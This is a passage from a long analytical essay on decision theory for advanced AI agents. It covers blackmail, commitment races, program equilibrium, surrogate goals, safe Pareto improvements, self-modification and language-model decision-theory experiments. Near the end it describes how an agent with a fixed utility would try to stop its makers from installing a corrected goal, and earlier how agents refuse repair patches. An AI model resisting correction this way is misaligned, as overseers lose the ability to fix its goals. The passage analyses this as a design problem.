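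Suppose an agent has decided to pay Omega, then realises that it might instead meet an opposite predictor, who gives $10,000 only to agents that would refuse Omega. Let *p* be the probability of meeting this second predictor instead of Omega. A policy of paying is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better if *p* is below about 33%. An agent that can't revise its prior will go on paying as if *p* were zero. An open-minded agent that settles on 40% will refuse, even if Omega is standing in front of it, because 40% is the probability it now thinks it should have started with.

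This protects an agent when its designers overlooked a possibility, which is probably the most common way for a prior to be wrong. It wouldn't save the vaccine, though, because that agent had considered H from the start but gave it too much weight. To correct the 0.9, the agent would need to learn from ordinary evidence, but then it might also stop paying in the original mugging.

Demski defended a broader version of the idea in 2024. LessWrong's entry, which he last edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probability without fully updating on evidence, and lists a later proposal called Geometric UDT. Some change seems necessary. Suppose Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the *same* coin toss. By the original calculation, the agent should pay every time, but few people would go on paying for years. The hard part is deciding which discoveries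 should change the prior. If the agent decides this after seeing the evidence, it will have an incentive to reclassify any inconvenient evidence as a new discovery.

### Utilities without an upper limit

A broad prior can also leave an agent unable to compare its policies. Suppose a policy has probability 1/2 of giving utility 2, probability 1/4 of giving 4, probability 1/8 of giving 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the sum grows without limit. If every policy has a sum like this, the agent can't use expected utility to choose between them.

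Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that this happens under very general conditions. For priors of the same kind as the universal prior and utility functions that a program can compute, expected utilities converge to definite values if and only if the utility function is bounded, meaning that its values stay between two fixed limits. Convergence fails for unbounded utility functions because a slightly longer program can describe an enormously larger number. Adding a hundred bits to a program divides its weight by about 10³⁰ but can easily multiply the utility by far more.

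de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that choose policies while interacting with an unknown environment. If utility is unbounded, computable and depends only on what the agent perceives, expected utility gives the agent no way to choose. He mentions several ways out, such as considering fewer hypotheses or using a utility function that no program can compute. The simplest is to use a bounded utility, which guarantees that the sums converge.

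A constant utility isn't a function of what the agent perceives, so the 2009 theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But if the agent is unsure of the constant's value, its expected utility can still diverge, for example if it gives probability 1/2 to the value 2, 1/4 to the value 4, and so on. Defining the constant to lie between 0 and 1 prevents this, because its expected value is then also between 0 and 1 under any prior. The scores in QACI already have these limits.

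This fault comes from maximising expected utility, not from TDT. An agent using causal decision theory with the same prior and an unbounded utility would have to add up the same kind of series. TDT-style theories change the probabilities in the sum, but bounding the utility makes the sum finite whatever the probabilities are.

Even when the sum for every policy is finite, there may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to general utility functions, describes an agent that should take a certain action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. For example, acting on day *n* might be worth 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), and never acting might be worth 0. Every utility is between 0 and 1, but waiting another day before acting is always better. The paper therefore requires utility to be continuous. In this example, never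 acting would then have to be worth about as much as acting after an extremely long delay. A designer could instead set a deadline, and the agent would wait until the last day to act.

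## Threats, bargains and early commitments

A blackmailer tries to pick victims who will pay. An agent can therefore suffer because of what others predict it will do, even when its goal is good and its beliefs are correct.

### When a threat pays

Suppose an agent runs a group of clinics, and its utility is the number of patients it treats. If nobody interferes, it treats 100. A blackmailer threatens to attack the clinics' computers unless the agent pays her $40,000. Paying would leave the agent enough money to treat 60 patients. The attack would cut the number to 20 and cost the blackmailer $10,000.

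Once the agent has refused, she gains nothing by spending the $10,000, so the threat is believable only if she has bound herself to carry it out. Assume that she has, and let *q* be the probability that the agent pays. Her expected profit from threatening, in thousands of dollars, is

40*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 50*q* − 10.

She profits if *q* is above 20%. Otherwise she does better to leave the clinics alone.

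A causal agent decides what to do after the threat has arrived. It can treat 60 patients if it pays and 20 if it refuses, so it pays, and a blackmailer who foresees this will threaten it. A UDT agent compares policies instead. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, she will threaten an agent whose policy is to pay, and it will treat 60 patients. She won't threaten an agent whose policy is to refuse, so it will treat all 100.

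Refusing can be better even if her forecasts are imperfect. If she is right with probability *p*, and threatens whenever she expects payment, refusing is worth 100*p* + 20(1 − *p*) patients and paying is worth 60*p* + 100(1 − *p*). Refusing is better if *p* is above two-thirds. At 90% accuracy, refusing is worth 92 patients and paying is worth 64.

### Who adapts to whom

Calculations like this are the basis for a common claim that TDT-style agents don't give in to threats and so rarely receive any. The claim fits UDT better than the original TDT, which would first update on having received the threat. Even for UDT, the claim assumes that the blackmailer adapts to the agent. She could instead choose a policy of threatening everybody, whatever she predicts.

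| | She threatens only if she predicts payment | She threatens regardless |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's policy is to pay** | 60 patients; she gains $40,000 | 60 patients; she gains $40,000 |
| **Agent's policy is to refuse** | 100 patients; she gains nothing | 20 patients; she loses $10,000 |

If the agent is certain to refuse, the threatener does best to threaten only those who will pay. If the threatener is certain to threaten, the agent does best to pay. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own policy. The rule that each side should choose its best policy doesn't determine which equilibrium they will reach.

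*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2023) raises this problem for the advice that an agent should simply commit to a fair demand. The advice assumes the other side will respond to the commitment. But the agent avoids responding to the other side's commitments so that nobody can exploit it, and the other side may reason the same way. Being the better predictor can even be a disadvantage, as in Slepnev's game, where the human wrote 9 because he expected the agent to foresee it.

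A UDT agent may not know what kind of blackmailer it will meet. If a fraction *s* of blackmailers threaten regardless and the rest predict perfectly, refusing is worth 100 − 80*s* patients and paying is worth 60, so the agent should pay if it expects more than half to threaten regardless. Defenders of the theory reply that it should still refuse anyone who *became* stubborn in the hope of payment, because paying her would encourage others to do the same. That seems right, but the agent then has to know both that a blackmailer is stubborn and why.

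*Blackmail, continued* argues that even a perfect UDT agent must sometimes give in, because it shares the world with people who are not UDT agents. Suppose the blackmailer sends the same demand to 100 clinic operators and can't tell them apart. If 70 pay and 30 refuse, she gains $2.8 million and spends $300,000 on attacks. One more refusal would not deter her, because the scheme makes money unless at least 80 refuse. So each operator that refuses treats 20 patients instead of 60, unless its decision is linked to enough of the others' decisions to deter her. The post accepts that a perfectly rational blackmailer who could read minds would leave the UDT agents alone.

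Schwarz calls FDT's advice about blackmail "insane". As with Bomb, defenders can reply that we should judge the agent's policy. But in this case the reply depends on how blackmailers choose their victims, which is not part of the decision theory.

The agent must also recognise threats. A bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying is not blackmailing her, because repossession serves the bank's interests anyway. A blackmailer gains from carrying out an attack only through its effect on people who might pay. But this distinction depends on a default, meaning what would have happened otherwise, and *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* points out that payoffs alone don't identify it. Without a default, refraining from blowing up someone's car looks like a gift, and demanding money for it looks like a trade. The post suggests that people who call something blackmail are reporting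 an intuition that they should not cooperate. If so, a designer who tells the agent never to give in to blackmail must still specify which demands it should refuse.

### Racing to commit

Two drivers are heading straight for each other in a game of chicken. Each can dare, by driving on, or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, with the first driver's listed first:

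| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **First driver swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

A driver who gives probability *s* to the other swerving expects 5*s* − 9(1 − *s*) from daring and 3*s* + (1 − *s*) from swerving. Daring is better if *s* is above 5/6. If each driver thinks the other is 90% likely to swerve, each expects 3.6 from daring and 2.8 from swerving, so both dare and they crash. Drivers with correct beliefs can also crash. In the equilibrium where both drivers behave alike, each dares one time in six, and they crash one time in 36.

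Now suppose one driver throws her steering wheel out of the window while the other watches. He can get 1 by swerving or −9 by driving on, so he swerves, and she gets 5. Each driver therefore wants to be the first to commit. If both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they both get −9.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that any agents that choose purely by expected consequences can get into a commitment race. They will threaten whoever seems likely to give in, and they will give in to credible threats themselves, however those threats came about. An agent moves "first" if it commits before learning what the other has committed to, even if the other did so years earlier. Thinking for longer is therefore risky, because the agent may discover a commitment that it would then have to respect. Both agents would do better if they learned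 more before committing, but each has a reason to commit while it still knows little.

Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. This prevents some foolish commitments, because a policy can specify a different response to each discovery, but it doesn't end the race to commit first. If an updateless driver can read the other driver's program, and her policy is to swerve when she sees that the other driver will dare, she gives the other driver a reason to dare. As DiGiovanni argues, updatelessness leaves each side with an incentive to limit how much its decisions depend on the other's.

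Kokotajlo's post imagines two AIs that resolve to punish bullies. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Years later they meet, each regards the other as a bully, and they go to war. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AIs, gives a simpler case in a research agenda of April 2026. Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could promise to lower its demand if it found that the two clashed, but this promise would give the other a reason to demand more.

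Kokotajlo was not certain the problem was serious. He accepted that damaging fights are fairly rare among people today, but thought AIs might bind themselves more firmly, by changing their own code, and might have less to fear from retaliation. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, though he thinks people who make the usual arguments for this are overconfident. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, proposed that an AI avoid simulating the other side until it had committed. Within days its author reported a possibly fatal flaw, but he still hoped his scheme could stop a small overlap between two demands from leading to disaster.

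Yudkowsky has proposed a way to resist unfair demands without always refusing them. Suppose one agent proposes how to divide $10, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. If the second agent thinks $5 each is fair and is offered $4, it accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. If it accepts 83% of the time, the proposer gets an average of 0.83 × $6 = $4.98, which is less than the $5 it would get from a fair split. The second agent gets an average of $3.32, whereas it would get nothing if it always refused. In the clinic example, the agent could pay 19% of the time. The blackmailer would then lose an average of $500 by threatening, and even if she attacked after every refusal, the agent would still treat an average of 27.6 patients instead of 20.

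This greatly reduces the losses from disagreements about fairness. It does not remove the incentive to commit first, because it deters only an opponent who takes the agent's policy into account. An opponent who expects most agents to back down may still make a large demand and refuse to consider the agent's policy.

These problems can arise with any goal that others can damage or compete for. If the agent valued forests instead of patients, the blackmailer would threaten the forests, and her expected profit would still be 50*q* − 10. Christiano's U is vulnerable too, because anyone who can harm what the simulated people care about can lower it. By the earlier test, then, the fault is not in the goal. TDT-style theories share it with causal decision theory, since a causal agent that can rewrite itself has the same reason to commit early. Unlike the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem,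 the fault appears only when other agents are present.

The agent's goal does affect who gets hurt, because people who threaten an agent that cares about human beings will threaten human beings. Kokotajlo warns that if an AI with good values got into fights with many other agents, we might wish we had built one whose goal was to make paperclips.

### Programs that read each other's code

Agents that can inspect each other can also make cooperative commitments. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, describe the standard example for the prisoner's dilemma:

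```
if the other program is identical to this one: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

With the payoffs given earlier for two copies, each player gets $1,000,000 if both submit this program. A player who submits anything else will face defection and get at most $1,000, so neither has a reason to switch. The players need not follow TDT. As DiGiovanni notes, reading a program is an ordinary causal process, so causal agents can use the same arrangement if they can choose programs in advance.

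The arrangement is fragile, because renaming a variable in one program makes both defect. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and colleagues showed how programs with different texts can cooperate. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem. Let S be the sentence "both cooperate". If S is provable, each finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and S is true. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable. A program that always defects can't exploit FairBot, because sound axioms don't prove that it cooperates.

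FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could gain another $1,000 by defecting. A second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove, from slightly stronger axioms, that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against the unconditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues call this cooperation robust because it depends on what the programs can prove about each other's behaviour and does not require identical code. Critch later proved a theorem for bounded reasoners, which are closer to real machines.

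Cooperation of this kind works best when both sides already agree on the outcome they want. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious improvement on mutual defection. Chicken has no such outcome, because one driver prefers payoffs of 5 and 1 while the other prefers 1 and 5. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe the general difficulty, which is that two programs can insist on different combinations of payoffs and end up in conflict. Results known as *folk theorems* show that commitments can support any achievable combination that gives each player at least what he could guarantee himself, but the theorems do not single out one.

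### Trade without contact

Some agents might cooperate without ever meeting or reading each other's code. Suppose one agent wants hospitals and has land on which it could build 2 hospitals or plant 30 forests. Another agent, in a galaxy the first can never reach, wants forests and has land on which it could plant 2 forests or build 30 hospitals. If each serves its own goal, they get 2 hospitals and 2 forests in total, but if each serves the other's goal, they get 30 of each.

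This is a prisoner's dilemma between strangers. If the two agents reason similarly, the first may conclude that its decision to plant forests makes it more likely that the other builds hospitals. Let *d* be the increase in that probability. By planting, the first agent gives up 2 hospitals and gains an expected 30*d*, so planting is worthwhile if *d* is above 1/15, or about 7%. A causal agent would build the 2 hospitals, since nothing it does can physically affect the other galaxy.

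Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that this reasoning could apply across a sufficiently large universe. Such a universe would contain many agents that reason alike, and each could better achieve its own goals if all of them gave some weight to one another's values. An agent that accepted the argument would estimate what distant agents tend to value and spend some of its resources promoting those values.

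Its designers might count the spending as a loss. If they care about hospitals on Earth but wrote a goal that counts hospitals everywhere, they lose 2 hospitals for 30 that mean little to them, and the mistake is in the goal. If the goal counted only hospitals on Earth, the agent would have nothing to gain from this trade. But even designers who value distant hospitals lose if the agent has overestimated *d*. The agent will never receive a message correcting its estimate, and there is no agreed method for making one. Designers may also reject the decision theory and regard the exchange as a gift to strangers.

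People often picture such trades as a chain of simulations, in which one civilisation simulates another that is simulating it, and so on without end. Critch argued in 2023 that reasoning is a much cheaper method. He refers to Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem. Let *x* be "everyone cooperates", and suppose that everyone will cooperate if it is provable that □*x* → *x*, where □ again means "it is provable that". Then PA can prove each of these lines:

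1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), which is true by logic alone.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), which follows from line 1.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, which is the assumption about how the agents behave.
4. □*x* → *x*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), because line 4 is provable.
6. *x*, from lines 3 and 5.

The agents thus reach agreement in six lines without simulating one another.

Critch also thinks that norms many civilisations would accept matter more than bargains with one distant partner at a time. He compares the search for these norms to moral philosophy and suggests that respect for boundaries is probably one of them. Under this norm, people should ask before entering someone's house, and aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth. He hopes this will reassure people who worry about threats from distant agents, since a society of such agents might refuse to tolerate threats.

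Critch doesn't attempt a full argument that boundaries would be a common norm, and the lemma doesn't favour good norms over bad ones. It shows only how agents already disposed to cooperate on *x* can do so. A commenter on his argument doubted that very powerful agents would have much interest in cooperating, because they have little to fear from others. Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and follow such norms, and he does not offer them as a solution to AI safety.

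### Surrogate goals

Designers could try to make failed bargains less harmful without deciding who should win them. In 2017 Tobias Baumann proposed giving an agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that draws threats away from what its designers care about. The clinic agent, for instance, could treat the blackmailer burning $10,000 of her own money as seriously as an attack on its computers. She could then threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent pays her just as often, her expected profit is still 50*q* − 10, so she loses nothing by switching. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, it still treats 100 patients, compared with 20 after an attack.

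The blackmailer must believe that the agent will respond in the same way to both threats. If it gave in less often to the new one, she would prefer the old one. If it responds identically, she has no reason to prefer either, so the designers may also want the agent to resist attacks on its computers slightly more. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the agent doesn't have to change its values, because it can adopt a policy of conceding to harmless threats as often as to harmful ones. An agent with a constant utility could therefore use the method without anyone rewriting the constant.

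Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could behave in this way in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt and ask the model to adopt one. Another method used three separate prompts. The first asked whether the text contained a surrogate threat, the second translated it into the ordinary threat, and the third asked for a response to the translation without revealing that the original threat was harmless.

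The three-step method and fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the desired responses, matched the model's ordinary responses closely. The simple prompt did much worse. The researchers also tested the methods on 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, where the surrogate goal should have had no effect. The three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1–5% and fine-tuning by about 9%. The simple prompt changed them by more than 10% when the models could not reason before answering.

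These results show that the target of a threat can behave as the theory requires, at least in simple cases. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were old in 2026. GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that it gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. In the experiments, the target could only give in or refuse. If it could fight back, for example by answering a hostile advertising campaign with its own, it would be unclear what the matching response to burning money should be. The experiments did not test whether real opponents would switch to the harmless threat.

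### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*. A Pareto improvement makes nobody worse off, and it is safe if this holds however the players would have bargained. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries send representatives to settle a dispute over a desert. If both send troops and demand the desert, they fight and get −3 each. If one demands it and the other yields, they get 2 and 0, and if both yield they get 1 each. If both leave their troops at home, conflicting demands give each country 1. But an unarmed country that faces an armed one gets −5, so both normally arm.

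The countries can instead agree to send no troops, and tell their representatives to bargain as if conflicting demands still gave each country −3. The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. If the demands conflict, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and every other outcome stays the same, so the countries can tell that the agreement won't leave them worse off without knowing how likely each demand is. In the equilibrium where both representatives behave alike, each makes a demand a quarter of the time, and the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

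Formally, let Γ be the original game, Γ′ the new one, Π(Γ) the outcome when the representatives play Γ, and u the countries' real payoffs. Then Γ′ is a safe Pareto improvement if

u(Π(Γ′)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every player, with certainty.

The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. Each country must also make its instructions conditional on the other's, or one could cheat by sending troops. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that for every safe Pareto improvement there is a program equilibrium that achieves it, provided that the original game would give each player at least what that player could secure against a hostile opponent. But under their assumptions, deciding whether a game has such an improvement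 is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the method to payments between players, using the earlier game of chicken. They add an option for the second driver to concede, which gives him 0 and the first driver 8. He would never choose it without an agreement, because swerving is always better for him. The drivers agree what each result of a symbolic game of chicken will lead to, and then play that game. If the first driver dares and the second swerves in the symbolic game, the second concedes in the real one and the first pays him 3. They end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1.

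The agreement changes every payoff *v* in the original game to 0.5*v* + 2.5. Each driver now gets −2 instead of −9 when both dare, and 4 instead of 3 when both swerve. Daring is still better only if the other driver is more than 5/6 likely to swerve, so neither has a reason to drive differently. Crashes can still happen, because when both dare in the symbolic game, the agreement makes them crash for real with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, which averages to −2. In randomly generated games, allowing payments made such improvements possible much more often and made the gains much larger.

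Other recent work studies when players can rely on such agreements. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) covers commitments that the other players or an outside observer can verify afterwards. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) examines how players can infer that one game is a safe improvement on another without predicting how either will end. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses *renegotiation*, in which programs make their usual demands and look for a better outcome only if those demands clash. For example, one AI might demand 50% of a resource and another 80%, with a doomsday device as the penalty for disagreement. After renegotiation, they might still fight, but without the device.

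Two sides may fail to agree on an improvement that would benefit both, since several may be available and each side may prefer a different one. An agent may also raise its demands because it expects the agreement to protect it from the consequences, much as an insured driver may take more risks. If it does, its opponent will refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still trying to specify what an agent must do to show that it has not inflated its demands. The order of decisions may matter too, because an agent that makes its other commitments before adopting a surrogate goal can choose reckless ones, knowing that it will not suffer if they fail.

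The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the AIs or their developers could rule out these improvements by mistake. In one of its examples, developers sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult a human, but the AI would then have to judge for itself whether a change counted as a surrogate goal and whether consulting a human was impossible.

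## Whether the decision theory can be corrected later

If designers can't find a sound decision theory in time, they might hope to correct a flawed one later, or hope that the agent will notice the flaw and rewrite itself. A capable agent has a reason to improve how it makes decisions, because better decisions help it achieve its goals. But it would use its existing theory to decide whether to adopt a new one.

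### What a causal agent would change

Suppose an engineer is about to copy a causal agent, and the two copies will then play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. The agent can rewrite its own code first. If it makes itself cooperate with its copy, the engineer will copy that disposition too, so the agent expects $1,000,000 instead of $1,000 and makes the change. But suppose the agent can only rewrite its code just after the copying. Its choice then has no physical effect on the other copy. Cooperating seems to cost it $1,000 whatever the other copy does, so it leaves its code alone.

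Soares and Fallenstein, who describe this case, point out that the agent wants the same thing at both moments. Only what it can still cause has changed. A causal agent that could rewrite itself completely would therefore adopt a theory that counts only what the rewrite can still influence, and it would keep the time of the rewrite as a permanent cut-off.

Suppose the agent rewrites itself at noon on Monday and then meets two of Newcomb's predictors. The first read its code on Sunday, and the second will read it on Tuesday. The new code can affect only the second forecast, so the agent resolves to take both boxes from the first predictor and only box B from the second. It will usually get only $1,000 from the first and $1 million from the second.

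This remaining weakness matters because anyone who has the agent's original code can put the agent in a problem that began before the change. In Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail case, a researcher obtains the original code of a wealthy trading agent. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent then pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent knows this and, before he decides, can install a patch that would make it refuse.

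A causal agent declines the patch. The researcher forecasts its behaviour from the original code, so installing the patch now has no physical effect on his forecast. If he will release the virus anyway, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so the patch can only lose money. The agent might even pay $49 million to avoid it. A TDT-style agent installs the patch because the program the researcher is studying would make the same decision, and he then leaves the agent alone.

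### Which faults a TDT-style agent would keep

A TDT-style agent also judges any repair by its present theory. It will correct factual mistakes. For example, if it learns that a predictor runs a disguised copy of its code, it can add the missing arrow to its diagram. But if its rule for drawing arrows recognises only exact copies, it sees no link between its choice and that of a slightly different program that already exists, so it expects no benefit from a better rule in that case. The causal agent had the same problem on a larger scale.

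An updateless agent with a bad prior would reject the repair. Suppose the makers of the agent that threw away 100 doses of vaccine offer a patch that would make it keep the stock once it knows its favoured hypothesis is false. Under its prior, throwing the stock away is still worth 35 expected doses more than keeping it, so the agent would refuse the patch and sacrifice up to 35 expected doses to avoid it.

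Spurious proofs are sometimes easier to repair. Suppose an agent will face the five-and-ten problem tomorrow, and tonight it can install a simple program that compares the two amounts and takes the larger. If it can prove that the new program will take the $10 and that its present code will take the $5, it has a good reason to switch. But the agent decides whether to switch by searching for proofs, and a badly ordered search can find a spurious proof that switching brings nothing. The earlier derivation also works with "install the new program" in place of "take the $10".

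Even this repair fails in Troll Bridge. Suppose the agent can hand control to a program that always crosses, and the troll treats that program as the agent. The earlier argument about crossing then applies to installing the program. The agent can prove that installing it yields a utility of −10, so it chooses not to.

### Trusting a successor

An agent may be unable to approve a repair that it wants, an obstacle Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule in the same formal system. The successor might be a new machine or the agent's own rewritten code. The reason to build it is that it will be faster and will find proofs that the agent has not found.

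Let S be the sentence "this action is safe", and suppose the successor will act if it finds a proof of S. To approve the successor in advance, the agent must prove □S → S (if S is provable, then S is true) for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions where it can already prove S. The agent would therefore have to check each of the successor's possible actions itself, which would leave it with little need for a successor.

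The agent can get round this by accepting a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let system 0 be Peano arithmetic, and let each later system add the axiom that everything the previous system proves is true. An agent that uses system 100 can trust a successor that uses system 99, which can trust one that uses system 98, and so on. After a hundred replacements, each meant to improve the agent, it is back at Peano arithmetic and can no longer trust a successor in this way.

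A system that let every agent trust its successor as fully as itself would create a different problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's only goal is that someone eventually presses a button. It can prove that its successor will make sure this happens, so it doesn't press the button itself. The successor reasons the same way about the next agent, and nobody ever presses the button.

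Probabilistic reasoning considerably weakens the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, which limits what an agent can prove but doesn't stop it from being 99% confident that its successor's proofs are sound. The 2025 results of Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use this approach, but they describe when an agent keeps its properties from one version to the next. If its decision theory is flawed, solving the problem of trust may therefore make the flaw more likely to persist.

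### Leaving the theory to idealised reflection

Christiano proposed a way to avoid having the agent's first theory judge its replacement. In *Indirect decision theory*, he starts from a utility U that scores possible worlds, but he wants to leave open both what "if the agent does *a*" means and how probable each world is. He therefore defines a second function that scores actions directly:

U′(a) = how highly he would rate *a* after an idealised process of reflection.

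The agent takes the action with the highest expected U′. If the reflecting person would adopt some version of UDT, the scores will incorporate its recommendations, so the designer never has to write that version down.

The agent can act before it knows what reflection would conclude. Suppose it faces Newcomb's problem and thinks there is a 70% chance that reflection would favour TDT-style reasoning, under which taking one box scores 0.99 and taking both scores 0.01. It thinks there is a 30% chance that reflection would favour causal reasoning, which holds the contents of the opaque box fixed, so that taking one box scores 0.50 and taking both scores 0.51. Taking one box has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.843, and taking both has 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.16, so the agent takes one box.

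Christiano admits that this feels like a cheat, because a working AI must still reason about the consequences of its actions. He answers that his definition leaves that engineering problem unchanged and removes only the danger of committing to a wrong account of "what would happen if". He also thinks U′ is no harder to define than U, because a possible world is an enormous thing to judge, whereas an action is "close to home". The reflecting person has to understand what each action leads to, but she only needs to be as wise as the AI, since the AI can't act on consequences it can't foresee.

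Christiano's own reservation is about how such an AI would work internally. It probably won't list every action, score each and take the best. It may have to decide what to think about, and it may consist of many parts that pursue smaller goals. Aiming for high expected utility in the world could hold those parts together, and Christiano isn't sure that aiming for high U′ could do the same. He regards this as the best reason to study decision theory now, though he finds the case weaker than people often assume and isn't convinced that delegation would fail.

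Soares and Fallenstein want designers to understand the decision theory before they build the system. They distrust testing, because a powerful system will meet situations its programmers never imagined. They cite an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to produce an oscillating circuit but instead used the tracks on its own circuit board as a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. If a programmer can't say what the best decision would be even with unlimited computing power, they argue, she is probably not ready to build a machine that approximates it. They also show that the right preferences aren't enough, using the example of the causal agent that refuses its patch.

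That example is a strong argument against leaving the repair to a causal agent, but a weaker one against Christiano's proposal. The causal agent refuses the patch because it uses causal reasoning to judge any replacement for causal reasoning, whereas an agent that maximises U′ defers to the reflecting person. A blackmailer who read that agent's original code would see that it refuses to pay if reflection favours refusing, and he would leave it alone, provided that the agent could work out what reflection favours. The argument about testing still applies, because designers who had delegated the theory would have no independent account of a good decision to check the agent's decisions against.

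Delegation would be circular if the agent needed the right decision theory to find out what reflection recommends. U′ largely avoids this because it gives each action its own score. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action does not need to work out what would have happened if its program had returned something else. The reflecting person settles that question for it, much as the user's answer does in QACI.

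The agent still needs some decision theory to start with. It must decide how long to spend estimating the scores, and a blackmailer's deadline may pass before it has estimated them well. It also needs a prior over what reflection would conclude, and that prior may be mistaken. The agent's influence over the reflecting person is a harder problem. If she can foresee the agent's policy, the scores depend on that policy, and the agent must either count this influence or treat the scores as given. As with the simulated judge, the two approaches can lead to opposite actions. The agent can't wait for reflection to tell it which to use, because its choice may already affect what reflection concludes. So delegation reduces the amount of decision theory that designers must settle in advance, but they would still have to specify correctly how the agent treats this influence.

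### What language models say and what they do

Current language models start with whatever way of making decisions their training produced. In 2024, Oesterheld and others published a set of questions on Newcomb-like problems, which tests whether a model knows what each theory recommends and which option the model itself prefers. More capable models leaned further towards the evidential answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same trend, and also finds that models lean further that way when they have more computation for reasoning. The questions don't measure agreement with FDT separately, but in 102 transcripts Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 it concluded that FDT agreed with evidential decision theory, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed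 with causal decision theory, and it followed FDT in 10. No expert had checked these conclusions, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model may have noticed it was being tested. Results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, fit less well with the idea that models follow FDT. Emery Cooper examined 17 questions on which it didn't fully endorse the evidential answer, and judged that FDT agreed with that answer on 13.

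Stated preferences may not carry over to behaviour. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after reading how similar the other player was to them, from 0% to 100%. Six defected at 0% and cooperated every time once the figure passed a threshold between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its games, and never at 100%, where the case for cooperating is strongest. Cooperation is also weak evidence of a decision theory. When Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the figure came from random dice or coins, only two treated it as mostly meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated at 100%. A designer who hoped to delegate decision theory to such a model would need to know that it responds to real dependence between choices,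 but this experiment suggests that some models respond to the word "similar".

### Letting the makers switch it off

If an agent won't repair itself, its makers may have to do it, and a fixed utility gives the agent no reason to let them. Suppose the makers of an agent with Christiano's U discover an error in the brain data and want to install a corrected goal, V. The agent expects U to be 0.8 if it carries on and 0.3 if a successor pursues V instead. It may know that V is what they meant, but it maximises U, so it tries to stop them. It also resists a new decision theory if it expects, using its present one, that the change would lower U.

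The agent would still accept the correction if it expected the simulated people to want it. It also has a reason to listen to its makers while it is unsure about U, but that reason weakens as it becomes better than they are at predicting U.

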